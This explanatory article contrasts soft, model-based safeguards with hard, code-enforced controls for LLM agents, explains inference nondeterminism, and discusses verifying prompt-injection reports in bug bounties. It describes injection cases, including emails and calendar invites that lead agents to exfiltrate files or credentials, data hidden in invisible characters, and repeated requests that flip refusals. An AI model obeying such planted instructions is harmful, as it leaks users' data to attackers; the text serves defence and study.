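# Soft and Hard Controls in Securing Machine Learning Systems

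## What are soft controls and hard controls?

A machine learning system is software built around a model, which is a program that learns its behaviour from patterns in training data instead of following rules written by a programmer. Engineers can secure such a system with soft controls or hard controls. A soft control is a safeguard whose effect depends on a learned model's behaviour or judgement, such as training that makes the model more likely to refuse dangerous requests, or a second model that checks the main model's output. A hard control is a limit enforced by code outside the model, using a stated rule that applies whatever the model outputs. The distinction applies to any learned model, but most current writing about it concerns language models that can take actions.

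### Language models, agents and prompt injection

A language model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude, takes in text and produces more text. *Practical LLM Security* (Harang, 2024) describes this process as a loop. The model computes a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of a word), and the software picks one token at random according to those probabilities and adds it to the text. The loop repeats until it meets a stopping condition. Because the choice is random, the same input can give different outputs, which engineers call nondeterminism.

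A developer who builds a product on a language model usually begins the model's input with a system prompt, which contains instructions about what the assistant is for and what it must not do. The user's request follows, and then perhaps a document or a web page. All of it reaches the model as one run of tokens, and nothing in the input reliably separates the instructions from the material to work on. Harang gives a harmless example in which someone asks for a German translation of a passage that tells the reader to forget the translation and give the square root of 144. A model might translate the passage, answer 12, or do both.

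An agent is a language model connected to software that carries out the actions it proposes. The model itself only writes text. To send an email, it writes a tool call, a structured request that names a function and fills in the recipient, the subject and the body. Ordinary code then reads the request and can either run the function or reject the request.

Prompt injection is an attack that places instructions in text a model reads, so that the model acts for the attacker. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains that the name dates from 2022 and invites comparison with SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by passing the command and the data to the database separately, so the database never treats the data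 as a command. A language model cannot enforce this separation, and David C doubts that prompt injection will ever have an equivalent fix. He gives the example of a recruiter's system that scores CVs, where a candidate hides an instruction in a CV for the system to approve it.

The CV is a case of indirect injection, in which the attacker leaves text where the system will find it. Direct injection comes through the user's own input. Ho's *Safeguarding AI against 'jailbreaks' and other prompt attacks* describes a user who coaxes a customer service bot into offensive replies, but the user can also be the victim. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes a staged attack on the company's staff in February 2026. A researcher emailed an employee a prompt for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and the employee ran it. The prompt mixed routine setup steps with instructions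 to read a file of cloud credentials and send the contents to an outside address. Claude sent the credentials in 24 of 25 runs. Because the request came from the user the agent was supposed to obey, a classifier (a model that labels inputs, outputs or actions as acceptable or not) had nothing unusual to detect.

### An assistant that reads the inbox and can send mail

An AI assistant might work for one employee of a company, reading her inbox and sending mail in her name. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) analyses a similar assistant that also has a calendar. The employee gains nothing by attacking the assistant, since it has only the access she already has. An outsider has plenty to gain and needs only to send her an email. The email could contain a hidden instruction to find her messages about an unannounced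 project and forward them to an address outside the company. To prevent this, the company would like a rule that the assistant does not email outsiders.

The rule could go in the system prompt: "Never email outsiders." When the employee asks for a summary of the day's mail, the model reads the rule, her request and the attacker's text, then generates a response. A well-trained model will usually write the summary. But if it generates a tool call to email the attacker, the email goes out, because the send function sends whatever it receives.

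The company could instead change the send function so that, before sending a message, it compares the domain of each recipient's address with the company's own and returns an error if they differ. Even if the attacker's email completely fools the model into writing the tool call, the function still blocks the message, and the project doesn't leak through this route.

The send function also blocks an email that the employee really did want to send to a customer, and no explanation from her will change that. Díaz, Kern and Olive (2025) note in *Google’s Approach for Secure AI Agents* that sending an email after reading a document is sometimes exactly what the user asked for and sometimes theft, and that a simple fixed rule cannot easily distinguish the two. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues note that restricting email to colleagues stops the leak but still leaves other attacks possible, such as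 having the assistant ask a coworker to ignore a security alert. A model might find that message suspicious, but the domain check will always allow it.

### A test for telling them apart

A control is soft if a wrong judgement by a learned model is enough to break it, and hard if something else would also have to go wrong. The sentence in the system prompt is therefore a soft control. The send function is a hard control because breaking it would also require another failure, such as a bug in the comparison or an administrator's mistake in the list of company domains. Anthropic makes nearly the same distinction between system prompts, classifiers and training, which shape what an agent "tends to do", and controls on its environment, which limit what it is able to do.

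A control is soft if it relies on the model's answer and hard if it doesn't, regardless of how often it fails. A soft control might hold in 999 cases out of 1,000, and a hard control with a bad bug might fail on the first day. A control that relies on the model's answer is soft even if the model is deterministic, because the model could give the same wrong answer every time.

The test also has to be applied to a specific rule, because a component can be a hard control for one rule and no control for another. The domain check is a hard control for "no mail to outside addresses" but does nothing to enforce "no misleading mail to colleagues". Harang's preferred way of keeping a secret is to never give the model access to it, which passes the test for almost any rule about that secret.

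### The reference monitor

The idea of enforcing a rule from outside the program it restrains comes from operating systems. In the early 1970s, the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, and some of them could write and run their own programs on it. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) treats a hostile user as the threat and bases its recommendations on the reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to reach another program, a file or a device against a list of what its user may do. The list is like a grid, with users and programs down the side, files and devices along the top, and the permitted operations (read, write, execute) in the cells. Because the check does not require guessing the program's purpose, it suits a program that an attacker may have written. It suits a language model's output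 for the same reason, if that output is treated, as Harang advises, as something an attacker can control.

Anderson set three requirements, and all of them bear on the inbox assistant.

- The mechanism must be tamper-proof. If the assistant also has a tool for writing files, and that tool can reach the file that lists the company's domains, the send function fails this requirement.
- It must always be invoked. A calendar tool that mails invitations to any address would carry data out of the company without ever calling the send function.
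- It must be small enough for people to analyse and test it completely, because otherwise they have no grounds for believing that it works in every case. A comparison of two domain names qualifies. A large language model does not come close.

Commercial systems of the time failed on these points. On one Honeywell computer, the HIS 635, the hardware kept each user's program inside its own area of memory, but it suspended this check for most of the work that the operating system did on a user's behalf. Anderson argued that the operating system itself could not serve as the monitor either, because it ran to 200,000 to 300,000 instructions and nobody could verify that much code. He also doubted that hiring attackers could replace verification, because if they fail to break in, the security of the system is still unknown.

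The concept assumes that the computer has correctly identified each user, that the hardware works, and that someone has secured the building and the communication lines. A monitor also enforces whatever list it has, even if the list was written carelessly.

### Common controls, sorted

The table sorts the controls that come up most often in work on agents. A sandbox is an isolated environment that restricts the files, processes and network a program can reach. An egress control restricts which outside addresses or services a system can send data to. A policy engine is a program that checks each requested action against written rules, then permits or refuses it.

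| Control | What it decides | On what evidence | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Nothing by itself; it makes some outputs more likely than others | The developer's instructions, mixed with all the other text the model reads | Soft |
| Safety training | Which requests the model tends to refuse | Patterns from training examples | Soft |
| Classifier | Whether an input, output or action counts as acceptable | Its resemblance to examples from training | Soft |
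| Model judge | Whether a proposed action fits the task | A language model's reading of the action and its context | Soft |
| Permissions | Whether an account may read, write or send | The account's entry in an access list | Hard |
| Sandbox | Which files, processes and networks a program can reach | Boundaries that an administrator or developer set | Hard |
| Egress control | Whether data may leave for a given destination | The address, and sometimes the credentials on the request | Hard |
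| Policy engine | Whether to allow an action, refuse it or ask the user | The action, its parameters and earlier actions, checked against written rules | Hard, if no model supplies the facts |

The condition in the last row matters in practice. Díaz and colleagues describe a policy engine that could block any purchase over $500 and ask the user to confirm one between $100 and $500. Those rules depend only on the purchase amount. Another rule stops an agent from emailing outsiders just after it has processed data from a known suspicious source, unless the user approves. This rule is hard if "suspicious" means a fixed list of sources, but soft if a classifier assigns the label, because one wrong label lets the email through. The engine runs the same code in both cases.

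### Unclear cases

A keyword filter is ordinary code and gives the same result every time, but it is a poor defence against prompt injection. David C warns against blocking known attack phrases, because attackers can reword them endlessly. Harang found a less obvious problem with a filter that stopped a company's chatbot from discussing a secret project by name. The chatbot replied normally to wrong guesses and refused only at the right one, so its refusal confirmed the name. By the test above, such a filter is a hard control over strings, since no model error can get the forbidden string past it. But the company wanted to protect the secret itself, and whether the chatbot reveals it in other words depends on the model.

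Perplexity's Comet, a web browser with a built-in agent, had an incomplete rule that was easier to fix. Zenity, a firm that sells security for agents, reported that a calendar invitation with hidden instructions could lead Comet to open files on the user's computer and send their contents to an attacker. Perplexity added code that blocks the agent from opening local file addresses. In January 2026 Zenity found that a variant form of address still got through, and Perplexity patched it the same day. The variant got through because the rule was incomplete, not because a model misjudged it. Engineers can close such gaps because a browser recognises a limited number of address forms, whereas no one could list every way to phrase a sentence.

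A classifier is a soft control even when code enforces its verdicts, because a single wrong verdict can let a bad command through. In Claude Code's "auto mode", for example, a model decides which commands may run without the user's approval, and software enforces its decisions. Anthropic reports that the model misses about 17% of "overeager" actions and mistakenly blocks about 0.4% of harmless commands. A classifier is safer when it can only add restrictions. Díaz and colleagues suggest that a model that predicts trouble from an agent's plan could trigger stricter rules. If a classifier can add refusals to a fixed rule but cannot grant exceptions, the rule stays hard because the classifier's mistakes never loosen it.

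The reverse arrangement, a rule written by a model and enforced by code, is harder to classify. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues call one version plan-then-execute. The employee says "send today's schedule to my boss John Doe". Before reading anything else, the model writes a plan with two tool calls, one to read today's calendar and then one to email John Doe, with the body left blank. Code then permits only those two calls. A hidden instruction in a calendar entry can't add a third call or, in this plan, change the recipient, though it can still rewrite the body of the email. The restriction to planned calls is therefore a hard control against anything the assistant reads later. Control over the quality of the plan is still soft, because a model wrote it, and an injection in the employee's own request would have shaped it from the start. Some requests also make a tight plan impossible. "Notify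 my regular collaborators that I will be on vacation" gives no addresses, so the plan has to leave the recipients open, and text in the inbox may then influence who they are.

Human approval is only partly a hard control. Code can hold every message until the employee clicks "send", whatever the model outputs, and that part is hard. But the decision to click rests on the employee's judgement, which is neither a learned model nor a stated rule. Microsoft describes checking risky actions with the user as the last line of defence, but people get careless. Anthropic found that users of Claude Code approved roughly 93% of its permission prompts. Even an attentive person can only judge what is on the screen. If a model wrote the summary she reads before clicking, an error in it can mislead her, and Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that an attacker could have the assistant hide stolen data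 in characters that do not display.

### A case without a language model

The distinction also applies to machine learning systems other than chatbots. Before he worked on language models, Harang built machine learning tools to protect individual computers at the security firms Invincea and Sophos, and he lists "deterministic systems to compensate for ML uncertainty" among that work. For example, a malware classifier might score each new program on how closely it resembles known malicious software, and quarantine any program that scores above a threshold. The classifier is a soft control, because an attacker can keep altering a malicious program until its score drops below the threshold. A fixed rule that only programs on the company's approved list may run is a hard control, because it blocks the altered program whatever its score.

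The classifier in this illustration is a soft control even if it gives the same file the same score every time, because a wrong score is enough to let the program in. This weakness is a concern outside language too. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that adversarial examples, inputs altered so that a model misclassifies them, remain an open problem in image recognition after more than a decade of research.

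### Other names for the same distinction

The most common alternative names are probabilistic and deterministic. Microsoft (2025) uses them for its defences against indirect prompt injection, which combine hardened system prompts, a technique called Spotlighting that helps a model tell untrusted text from instructions, and a detection tool called Prompt Shields with deterministic blocking of known ways to smuggle data out. David C writes of "deterministic (non-LLM) safeguards", where LLM stands for large language model. Díaz and colleagues pair deterministic controls with "reasoning-based" defences. Help Net Security's *Google’s $10,000 refund test shows why AI agents need zero trust* quotes two more recent Google writers, who say that the model handles the reasoning while the infrastructure "enforces strict limits". Zenity prefers soft guardrails and hard boundaries, a pairing it credits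 to Idan Habler, and says that the model has no influence over whether a boundary holds.

These names mostly refer to the same controls, but "deterministic" is a little misleading because it would include the malware classifier, which gives repeatable results but fails when its judgement is wrong. Sorting by location has a similar fault. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues divide defences into those in the model, those that rely on the user and those in the surrounding system. They put filters that use a second language model in the system group, though they acknowledge that such filters offer no guarantee. A filter of this kind makes an attack harder because the attacker must fool two models, but it is still a soft control.

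## Why does a model answer the same input differently?

Answers vary for three reasons. The software that runs a language model usually picks each token at random, using probabilities the model computes. The arithmetic behind those probabilities can give slightly different results from run to run. In an agent, the text that reaches the model also changes with the inbox, web pages and tools around it. An engineer can turn off the random picking with a setting and can remove the arithmetic differences, though this makes the model run more slowly, but the inbox, web pages and tools will keep changing while the system is in live use.

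### Choosing the next token

At each step the model gives a score to every token in its vocabulary, a fixed list that usually holds tens or hundreds of thousands of them. A function called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. If $z_i$ is the score of token $i$ and $T$ is a setting called the temperature, the probability of that token is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

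where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. A low temperature stretches the gaps between the scores, so the top token takes nearly all the probability. A high temperature shrinks the gaps and gives the other tokens a better chance.

Suppose a user asks a chatbot for something its developer trained it to refuse, and the reply can plausibly start with only three tokens. "Sorry" has a score of 3, "Sure" has 1 and "What" has 0. At a temperature of 1, the exponentials of these scores are 20.09, 2.72 and 1, and dividing each by their sum, 23.80, gives the probabilities. At a temperature of 0.5, the scores double to 6, 2 and 0 before the same calculation.

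| First token | Likely reply | Probability at T = 1 | Probability at T = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorry | A refusal | 84.4% | 98.0% |
| Sure | The answer | 11.4% | 1.8% |
| What | A question about the user's purpose | 4.2% | 0.2% |

The software then draws a number between 0 and 1. At a temperature of 1, a number below 0.844 gives "Sorry", one from 0.844 to 0.958 gives "Sure", and a higher one gives "What". An algorithm that only imitates randomness generates these numbers from a starting value called the seed. With the same seed and the same probabilities, the software makes the same choices again.

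The first word matters because it becomes part of the input for the second. The most likely continuation is an apology and a refusal after "Sorry", and the beginning of an answer after "Sure". The model can still refuse after "Sure", but it is less likely to. In this example, the same model given the same request opens with "Sure" in about one run in nine at the higher temperature and one in 56 at the lower one.

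In an agent, a difference of one token can change which action is taken. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) gives the example of a customer support agent that can look up an order or escalate the case to a human. With the paper's illustrative scores, the probability of the lookup is 87% at a temperature of 0.5, 64% at 1 and 45% at 2. The model then reads the result of whichever tool the agent calls, so two runs that differed by one token may soon be working from different information. If an assistant has just read an attacker's email, one token might determine whether it starts writing a summary or a tool call that sends the attacker a file.

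### Why temperature zero is not enough

A temperature of zero would make the formula divide by zero, so software treats that setting as an instruction to always take the token with the highest score. This is called greedy decoding. It involves no random draw, so the same input should give the same reply every time, but in practice the replies often differ.

The trouble starts with how computers store numbers. A floating-point number keeps a fixed quantity of significant digits, and the computer rounds off the rest. Imagine a computer that keeps three digits and has to add 1,230, 4 and 4. Working from the left, it gets 1,234, which it rounds to 1,230, and adding the other 4 brings it to 1,230 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,230 + 8 = 1,238, which it rounds to 1,240. The result depends on the order of the additions:

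$$(1230 + 4) + 4 = 1230 \qquad\text{but}\qquad 1230 + (4 + 4) = 1240$$

Real computers keep more digits than this, but bfloat16, the format most language models run in, still rounds 1.00012 to 1.

A graphics processor (GPU) splits a long sum among its many cores, and the routines that run a trained language model almost always combine the partial sums in a fixed order. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, argues that it is mostly wrong to explain changes in the order between runs, as is common, by saying that the GPU adds each partial sum whenever its core finishes. In the paper's test, a GPU multiplies the same two matrices 1,000 times, and the result is identical to the last bit every time.

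The size of the batch does change. A server processes several users' requests together because this makes better use of the hardware, and its routines divide up the sums according to the number of requests. When more people use the service, the batch grows and the sums are divided differently, which changes the rounding. No information leaks from one user's request into another's. If the server received exactly the same set of requests again, it would give the same replies. But a user sees only their own request and can't control the rest of the batch, so the variation looks random to them.

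The differences are tiny and usually don't change the text, but they matter when two tokens are nearly tied. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows two runs of the same question in which the model assigned slightly different probabilities to the next word at the same point. "Know" led "have" by 49.75% to 43.91% in one run, but "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64% in the other, so greedy decoding picked a different word.

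In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) measured how far the probabilities themselves move. They ran each test prompt 50 times alongside other prompts, using four models on three NVIDIA GPUs and a Huawei processor. Probabilities between roughly 0.1 and 0.9 moved noticeably, while those near 0 or 1 hardly moved, and the pattern was much the same for every model and processor. The pattern follows from softmax. With two candidate tokens, raising one token's score by 0.1 moves its probability from 50% to 52.5%, but from 98% only to 98.2%. Rounding might therefore change the outcome when the probability of a refusal is near 50%, but should not when the model strongly favours refusing.

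Fu and colleagues also point out that the effect persists at higher temperatures. The rounding changes the probabilities the software draws from, so it can pick a different token even with a fixed seed.

### A thousand identical requests

Thinking Machines Lab tested how much text this affects by sending the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times, at temperature zero, to Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct-2507, a large open model from Alibaba. The model gave 80 different replies, each 1,000 tokens long, and the most common one appeared only 78 times.

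All the replies were identical for the first 102 tokens, which included Feynman's date of birth. At token 103 they diverged, and the model gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" in 992 replies and "New York City" in the other 8. Both are true, so the difference doesn't matter here. But if the rarer reply had been harmful, a person who saw it once and reported it might have had trouble reproducing it.

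The lab then replaced the server's arithmetic routines, called kernels, with batch-invariant versions, which add numbers in the same order however many requests are in the batch. All 1,000 replies were identical. This is good evidence that batch size caused the variation in this setup, since the model, the prompt and the temperature stayed the same.

In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) ran 350 requests through Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct one at a time, then again in batches of changing size. The two replies to each request usually matched for hundreds of tokens. After the first differing token, most pairs had almost no further run of matching tokens, because each reply was now continuing from a different text.

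Long replies give these small differences more chances to matter, a particular problem for models that write out long reasoning before they answer. Yuan and colleagues tested four models with greedy decoding on 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. One was a small reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, whose accuracy on one set of competition maths problems had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across the 12 setups. When they switched from bfloat16 to a 32-bit format, which rounds far less, the deviation on those problems fell to zero. Higher precision makes a flip less likely but still possible, and small differences between setups remained on some other tests.

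### What identical answers cost

Batch-invariant kernels are slower because they don't use optimizations that suit only particular batch sizes. Thinking Machines Lab timed 1,000 short replies from a smaller model, Qwen-3-8B, on one GPU. The standard version of vLLM, an open-source program for serving models, took 26 seconds. The first deterministic version took 55 seconds, and a better attention kernel reduced this to 42 seconds, still about 60% longer than the standard version. The lab had not put much effort into speed.

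The developers of SGLang, a similar program, built on those kernels. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* reports an average slowdown of 34% for the two faster of its three configurations, and up to 55% for the slowest. It compares the 34% with the earlier 60%, but the two tests used replies of very different lengths, which may explain some of the improvement. In tests of 50 trials each, the ordinary mode produced up to 18 different outputs, while the deterministic mode always produced one. SGLang also accepts a seed with each request, so replies can repeat exactly even at a temperature above zero. LMSYS recommends the deterministic mode mainly for debugging and reproducing results.

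One drawback of this approach is that it slows every request in the batch. Gond and colleagues measured SGLang with 11 requests running at once. In ordinary mode, it generated 931 tokens per second. When one of the 11 requests needed a repeatable answer, the whole batch had to use the slower kernels, and the speed fell to 415 tokens per second.

Their own system, LLM-42, slows down only the requests that need it. It works as follows:

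1. The server generates a run of tokens in the ordinary, fast way.
2. It recomputes those tokens in a block of fixed size, so the additions always happen in the same order.
3. It keeps the tokens up to the first mismatch, replaces the mismatched token with the recomputed one, and discards the rest.
4. It continues from there, and the user receives only tokens that have passed the check.

Recomputing is fast because the server can check many tokens at once, whereas it has to generate them one by one. In tests, more than half the requests never needed a correction. When one request in 11 needed a repeatable answer, LLM-42 generated 911 tokens per second, within 3% of ordinary speed. However, each check in the prototype briefly pauses every request on the server, and the prototype cannot reuse stored work from earlier turns of a conversation.

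Other work from 2026 tries to reduce the slowdown further. *MarginGate* (2026) keeps LLM-42's method of repair but runs the check only when the leading tokens have close scores and a flip is likely. *CoRun* (2026) uses padding, which generally means adding dummy entries to a computation so that its shape stays constant, and applies it to much larger models, including DeepSeek-V3. *Detent* (2026) advertises batch-invariant serving at "near-stock speed". Speed may soon stop being much of an objection to repeatable answers, but that would not settle whether they make a soft control any safer.

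A company that runs an open model on its own machines can choose deterministic kernels and fix the seed, but a customer of a commercial service usually can't, since the provider controls the server. Hydari and Iqbal note that some providers accept a seed but promise only to try to make the output repeatable, because the systems behind the service can change.

### Changes around the model

Suppose a company's inbox assistant uses greedy decoding and batch-invariant kernels. An employee types "summarise today's mail" on Monday and again on Tuesday, and the assistant behaves differently because the mail is different. This is not nondeterminism, because the mail is part of the model's input. But the employee typed the same words both times and may never see the rest of what the model read.

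Other things can change besides new email. A web page may have a new paragraph, or a search engine may return its results in another order. A calendar tool may time out and return an error, which the model then tries to work around. The assistant may read a note on Tuesday that it saved to its memory on Monday. The provider may replace the model with a newer version. Hydari and Iqbal point out that a seed doesn't control any of these changes.

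The table shows what an engineer can do about each source of variation.

| Source of variation | Example | What removes it |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate sampling | The software draws "Sure" instead of "Sorry" | Greedy decoding, or a fixed seed if the probabilities stay the same |
| Numerical effects | A busier server rounds differently and swaps two nearly tied tokens | Batch-invariant kernels, or a check such as LLM-42's |
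| Changes in the surrounding system | A new email arrives or a tool fails | Recorded inputs and a fixed model version, in a test only |

In a test, engineers can record every email, web page and tool result, then feed the recordings back to the same version of the model. Hydari and Iqbal recommend logging all of these, along with the text the model received and each action the agent took, so that someone can later find where two runs diverged. In live use, an assistant can't rely on a saved copy of the inbox, because it has to read new mail. The inbox is also the part of the system that an attacker can change most easily.

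The sources of variation also affect each other. If a random draw on Monday leads the assistant to save an odd note, the note will still be there on Tuesday, and greedy decoding will reproduce its effect each time.

### How often refusals flip

Different wording is harmless in itself, but variation matters for security if it is large enough to turn a refusal into an answer. *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) tested this with 876 harmful requests from two standard collections, AdvBench and HarmBench. Each request went to four open models at four temperatures (0, 0.3, 0.7 and 1) with five seeds per temperature, which makes 20 replies per request from each model and 70,080 in total. Another model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, labelled every reply as a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance. A request counted as a flip if its replies didn't all receive the same label.

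| Model | Flips across all 20 replies | Flips at T = 0 (5 replies) | Flips at T = 1 (5 replies) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 18.4% | 4.9% | 12.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 27.3% | 5.1% | 23.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 26.3% | 9.2% | 22.8% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 27.7% | 12.0% | 18.4% |

A request counts as a flip if just one of its 20 replies differs from the rest, even if the difference is only between a refusal and a partial answer. When Larsen counted partial answers as refusals, the average flip rate across the four models fell from 24.9% to 11.4%. The models therefore still complied fully in some replies but not in others for about one request in nine.

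Some of the flips also come from the judge. At a temperature of zero, Qwen 2.5 gave five identical replies to each of 154 requests, but for 9 of those requests Claude labeled the identical replies differently. Larsen had left Claude at its default temperature of 1, so its labels were also sampled at random. He also had a second judge, Llama 3.1 70B, label the replies of two of the models. When he kept only the replies on which both judges agreed, the flip rate for those two models fell from 26.8% to 17.5%.

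At temperature zero, Qwen 2.5 worded its five replies differently for more than 80% of the requests, but the label changed for only 9%. Most of the time, the model refused in slightly different words.

The flips were most common when it was debatable whether the request was harmful. Larsen sorted the requests by keyword and called a request unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 replies shared a label. Of the 112 requests about copyrighted material, 89% were unstable, compared with 22% of the 118 about hacking and none of the 15 about self-harm. This fits what Fu and colleagues found about probabilities, since replies flip most easily when the alternatives are close to equally likely. The rate for hacking is still high enough to concern anyone who relies on refusals for security.

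All four models are small, and Larsen leaves open whether larger ones answer more consistently. He also used no system prompt and sent plain requests, without the tricks an attacker would add.

He also estimated how many times someone would have to make a request to get an answer. Out of 3,504 combinations of model and request, 454 produced full compliance at least once, and for these the median was two attempts. That means the typical request in this group succeeded about half the time, so these were mostly weak refusals rather than rare accidents. Twenty replies are too few to find rare accidents, since they would have only a 2% chance of catching a model that complied once in every 1,000 runs.

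## Why is an attack on a nondeterministic model hard to confirm?

An attack that works once may fail on the next five attempts, so a company that can't reproduce a reported attack can't tell whether the report was wrong. The company may also accept a false report, because a model's output can falsely state that it leaked a secret or sent an email. Both problems affect bug bounties, in which companies pay outside researchers to report security flaws. Someone at the company usually has to confirm a flaw before the researcher gets paid or an engineer can fix it.

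### Exploits and success rates

A conventional software exploit can usually be replayed. Microsoft's *Example Report Submissions to the MSRC* asks researchers for a proof of concept that triggers the flaw automatically and reliably. Its sample report describes a flaw in a Windows 10 sandbox, which was supposed to stop a restricted program from creating a certain kind of link to a folder it couldn't write to. The researcher supplied a small program that created the link anyway. Anyone with the same build of Windows could run the program and look for the link. Once Microsoft had changed the code, running the program again would show whether the change had worked.

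Some conventional bugs are erratic too, particularly those that depend on timing. Security Affairs' *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Programs* reports that Google plans special builds of Chrome to help researchers reproduce complex memory faults. But an engineer can often reproduce such a bug by finding and recreating the condition that triggers it.

A prompt injection has an attack success rate, the share of attempts in which it achieves its stated effect. Suppose a researcher writes an email that makes an inbox assistant forward a confidential file in 20% of attempts. Sampling, rounding and changes in the inbox all affect the outcome, and the researcher controls few of them. Even simplifying the attack is slow. If the researcher deletes a sentence and the next attempt fails, the sentence may have been essential, or the attempt may have been among the 80% that would have failed anyway.

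### Five failures in a row

The researcher reports the email, and an engineer at the company tries it five times. If the attempts are independent, each fails with probability 0.8, so the chance that all five fail is

$$0.8^5 \approx 0.33$$

About a third of the time, the engineer would see nothing wrong. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one success, an attack with success rate $p$ needs $n$ attempts, where

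$$1-(1-p)^n \ge 0.95 \quad\text{or}\quad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}$$

With $p = 0.2$ this gives 13.4, so the engineer needs 14 attempts.

| Success rate | Chance that five attempts all fail | Attempts for a 95% chance of one success |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | 5 |
| 20% | 33% | 14 |
| 8% | 66% | 36 |
| 5% | 77% | 59 |
| 1% | 95% | 299 |

An engineer trying to reproduce an attack doesn't know how often it succeeds, so they don't know when to stop trying. According to Google's *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet*, when an attempt fails, staff can't tell whether they did something wrong, the report is mistaken, or the behaviour happens about once in a hundred times. Sometimes they can't reproduce an attack even with a clear video of it.

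The calculation also assumes that the attack works equally often for the engineer and the researcher. Google warns that closely related models can respond differently, and that an issue can disappear and reappear as the tuning changes. If the email works 20% of the time in the researcher's account but 2% in the engineer's, there is about a 75% chance that all 14 of the engineer's attempts will fail.

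Reports can still be useful despite these difficulties. In the first year of its AI bounties, Google received more than 140 reports, and about one in six led a product team to make a change, similar to the rate across its other bounties. However, Google had excluded jailbreaks, which are attempts to get a model to break its own rules, so this figure is little evidence of how useful jailbreak reports are.

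### False confirmation

When an assistant writes "I have sent the file", the text alone doesn't prove that it did. It may have tried and failed, or never called the send function. Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program*, which covers the company's AI assistant, normally pays nothing when the model only simulates running code. GitHub, a Microsoft company that hosts software projects, won't pay for text from its coding assistant that resembles an access token, a secret code that lets software log in. A model trained on enough code can write a realistic token that doesn't work.

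Repeating the attack doesn't show that it worked, because a model may output a made-up secret on every attempt. With greedy decoding and deterministic kernels, it would output the same made-up secret each time, which could look like strong evidence that the secret was real.

To confirm an attack, a researcher needs to observe an effect outside the model's reply. One method is to plant a marker, such as a long random string, in a document that only the test victim's assistant can read. The researcher then sends the attack from another account and watches a test server. If the marker reaches the server, data from the document has leaked, since the model could not have guessed the string. The marker must not appear in the attack email, because the model could then copy it without opening the document. The researcher should also run the same test without the attack, to check that the assistant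 doesn't send the marker anyway.

If no marker arrives, the model may still have been fooled. An assistant could write the attacker's tool call, only for the send function to refuse it because it blocks outside addresses. The company needs to know both that the soft control failed and that the hard control worked. A record of proposed tool calls, kept alongside the server's log, would show this.

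### Errors by automated graders

Researchers often have another model judge the results, because reading thousands of replies takes too long. Larsen found that such a judge sometimes gave different labels to identical replies. These errors matter most for attacks that rarely work. Suppose a judge wrongly marks 2% of failed runs as successes. In 500 runs of an attack that never works, it would report about 10 successes, as many as a perfect judge would report for an attack that works 2% of the time.

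For data theft, ordinary code can avoid this problem by searching the server's log for the marker. But no marker can show whether a reply contains dangerous advice, so someone or something has to judge the text. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) pays for jailbreaks that extract detailed information about biological threats, and it uses an internal rubric to grade how detailed and accurate the replies are.

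### Changes between the report and the check

Microsoft says that reviewing a report, which includes reproducing the flaw, typically takes two weeks. The company may replace or retune the model in that time. If an attack worked in 20% of attempts on the day of the report, and an engineer later tries it 14 times without success, the change to the model may have stopped it by accident. The failures may also be bad luck, since an attack that still worked 20% of the time would fail 14 times in a row about 4% of the time. Running the attack again on the old version would help, if the company has kept it.

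Sometimes a company announces the change. OpenAI's bounty for biological risks set a date after which only GPT-5.6 would be in scope. Anthropic gives participants in its jailbreak bounty free access to a model alias, a name that points to the same model and classifiers as its latest live system. The alias helps them test the right system, but the system behind it can still change.

Checking a fix involves the same uncertainty. Suppose the company retrains its model, and an attack that used to work 20% of the time now fails 14 times in a row. This is good evidence that the attack works less often than it did, but not that it has stopped working. An attack that still worked 5% of the time would also fail 14 times in a row about half the time.

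A reward doesn't show that the company has fixed the flaw. Microsoft warns researchers that it may pay them before it releases a fix. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet* describes attacks in which the researcher Aonan Guan used prompt injection to steal access keys through coding agents. Anthropic paid him $100, GitHub $500 and Google an undisclosed amount, but none of them published a security advisory. People using older versions therefore had no warning that their agents might still be vulnerable.

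### OpenAI's 50% rule

On 25 March 2026, OpenAI (2026) opened a Safety Bug Bounty whose scope includes attacks that use someone else's text to hijack a user's agent. To qualify, an attack must make the agent do something harmful or leak sensitive information, and it must be "reproducible at least 50% of the time". SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks* reports a maximum reward of $7,500 for severe, consistently reproducible issues submitted with clear suggestions for a fix.

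It takes many attempts to tell whether an attack meets this threshold, and OpenAI's announcement doesn't specify how many. If a researcher succeeds in 4 attempts out of 10, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 17% to 69%, so the true success rate could be well below the threshold or well above it. (A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method whose ranges include the true rate about 95% of the time.) Even 40 successes in 100 attempts give an interval of about 31% to 50%.

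If OpenAI made 10 attempts and required at least 5 successes, it would have a 37% chance of accepting an attack with a true success rate of 40%, and a 17% chance of rejecting one with a true success rate of 60%.

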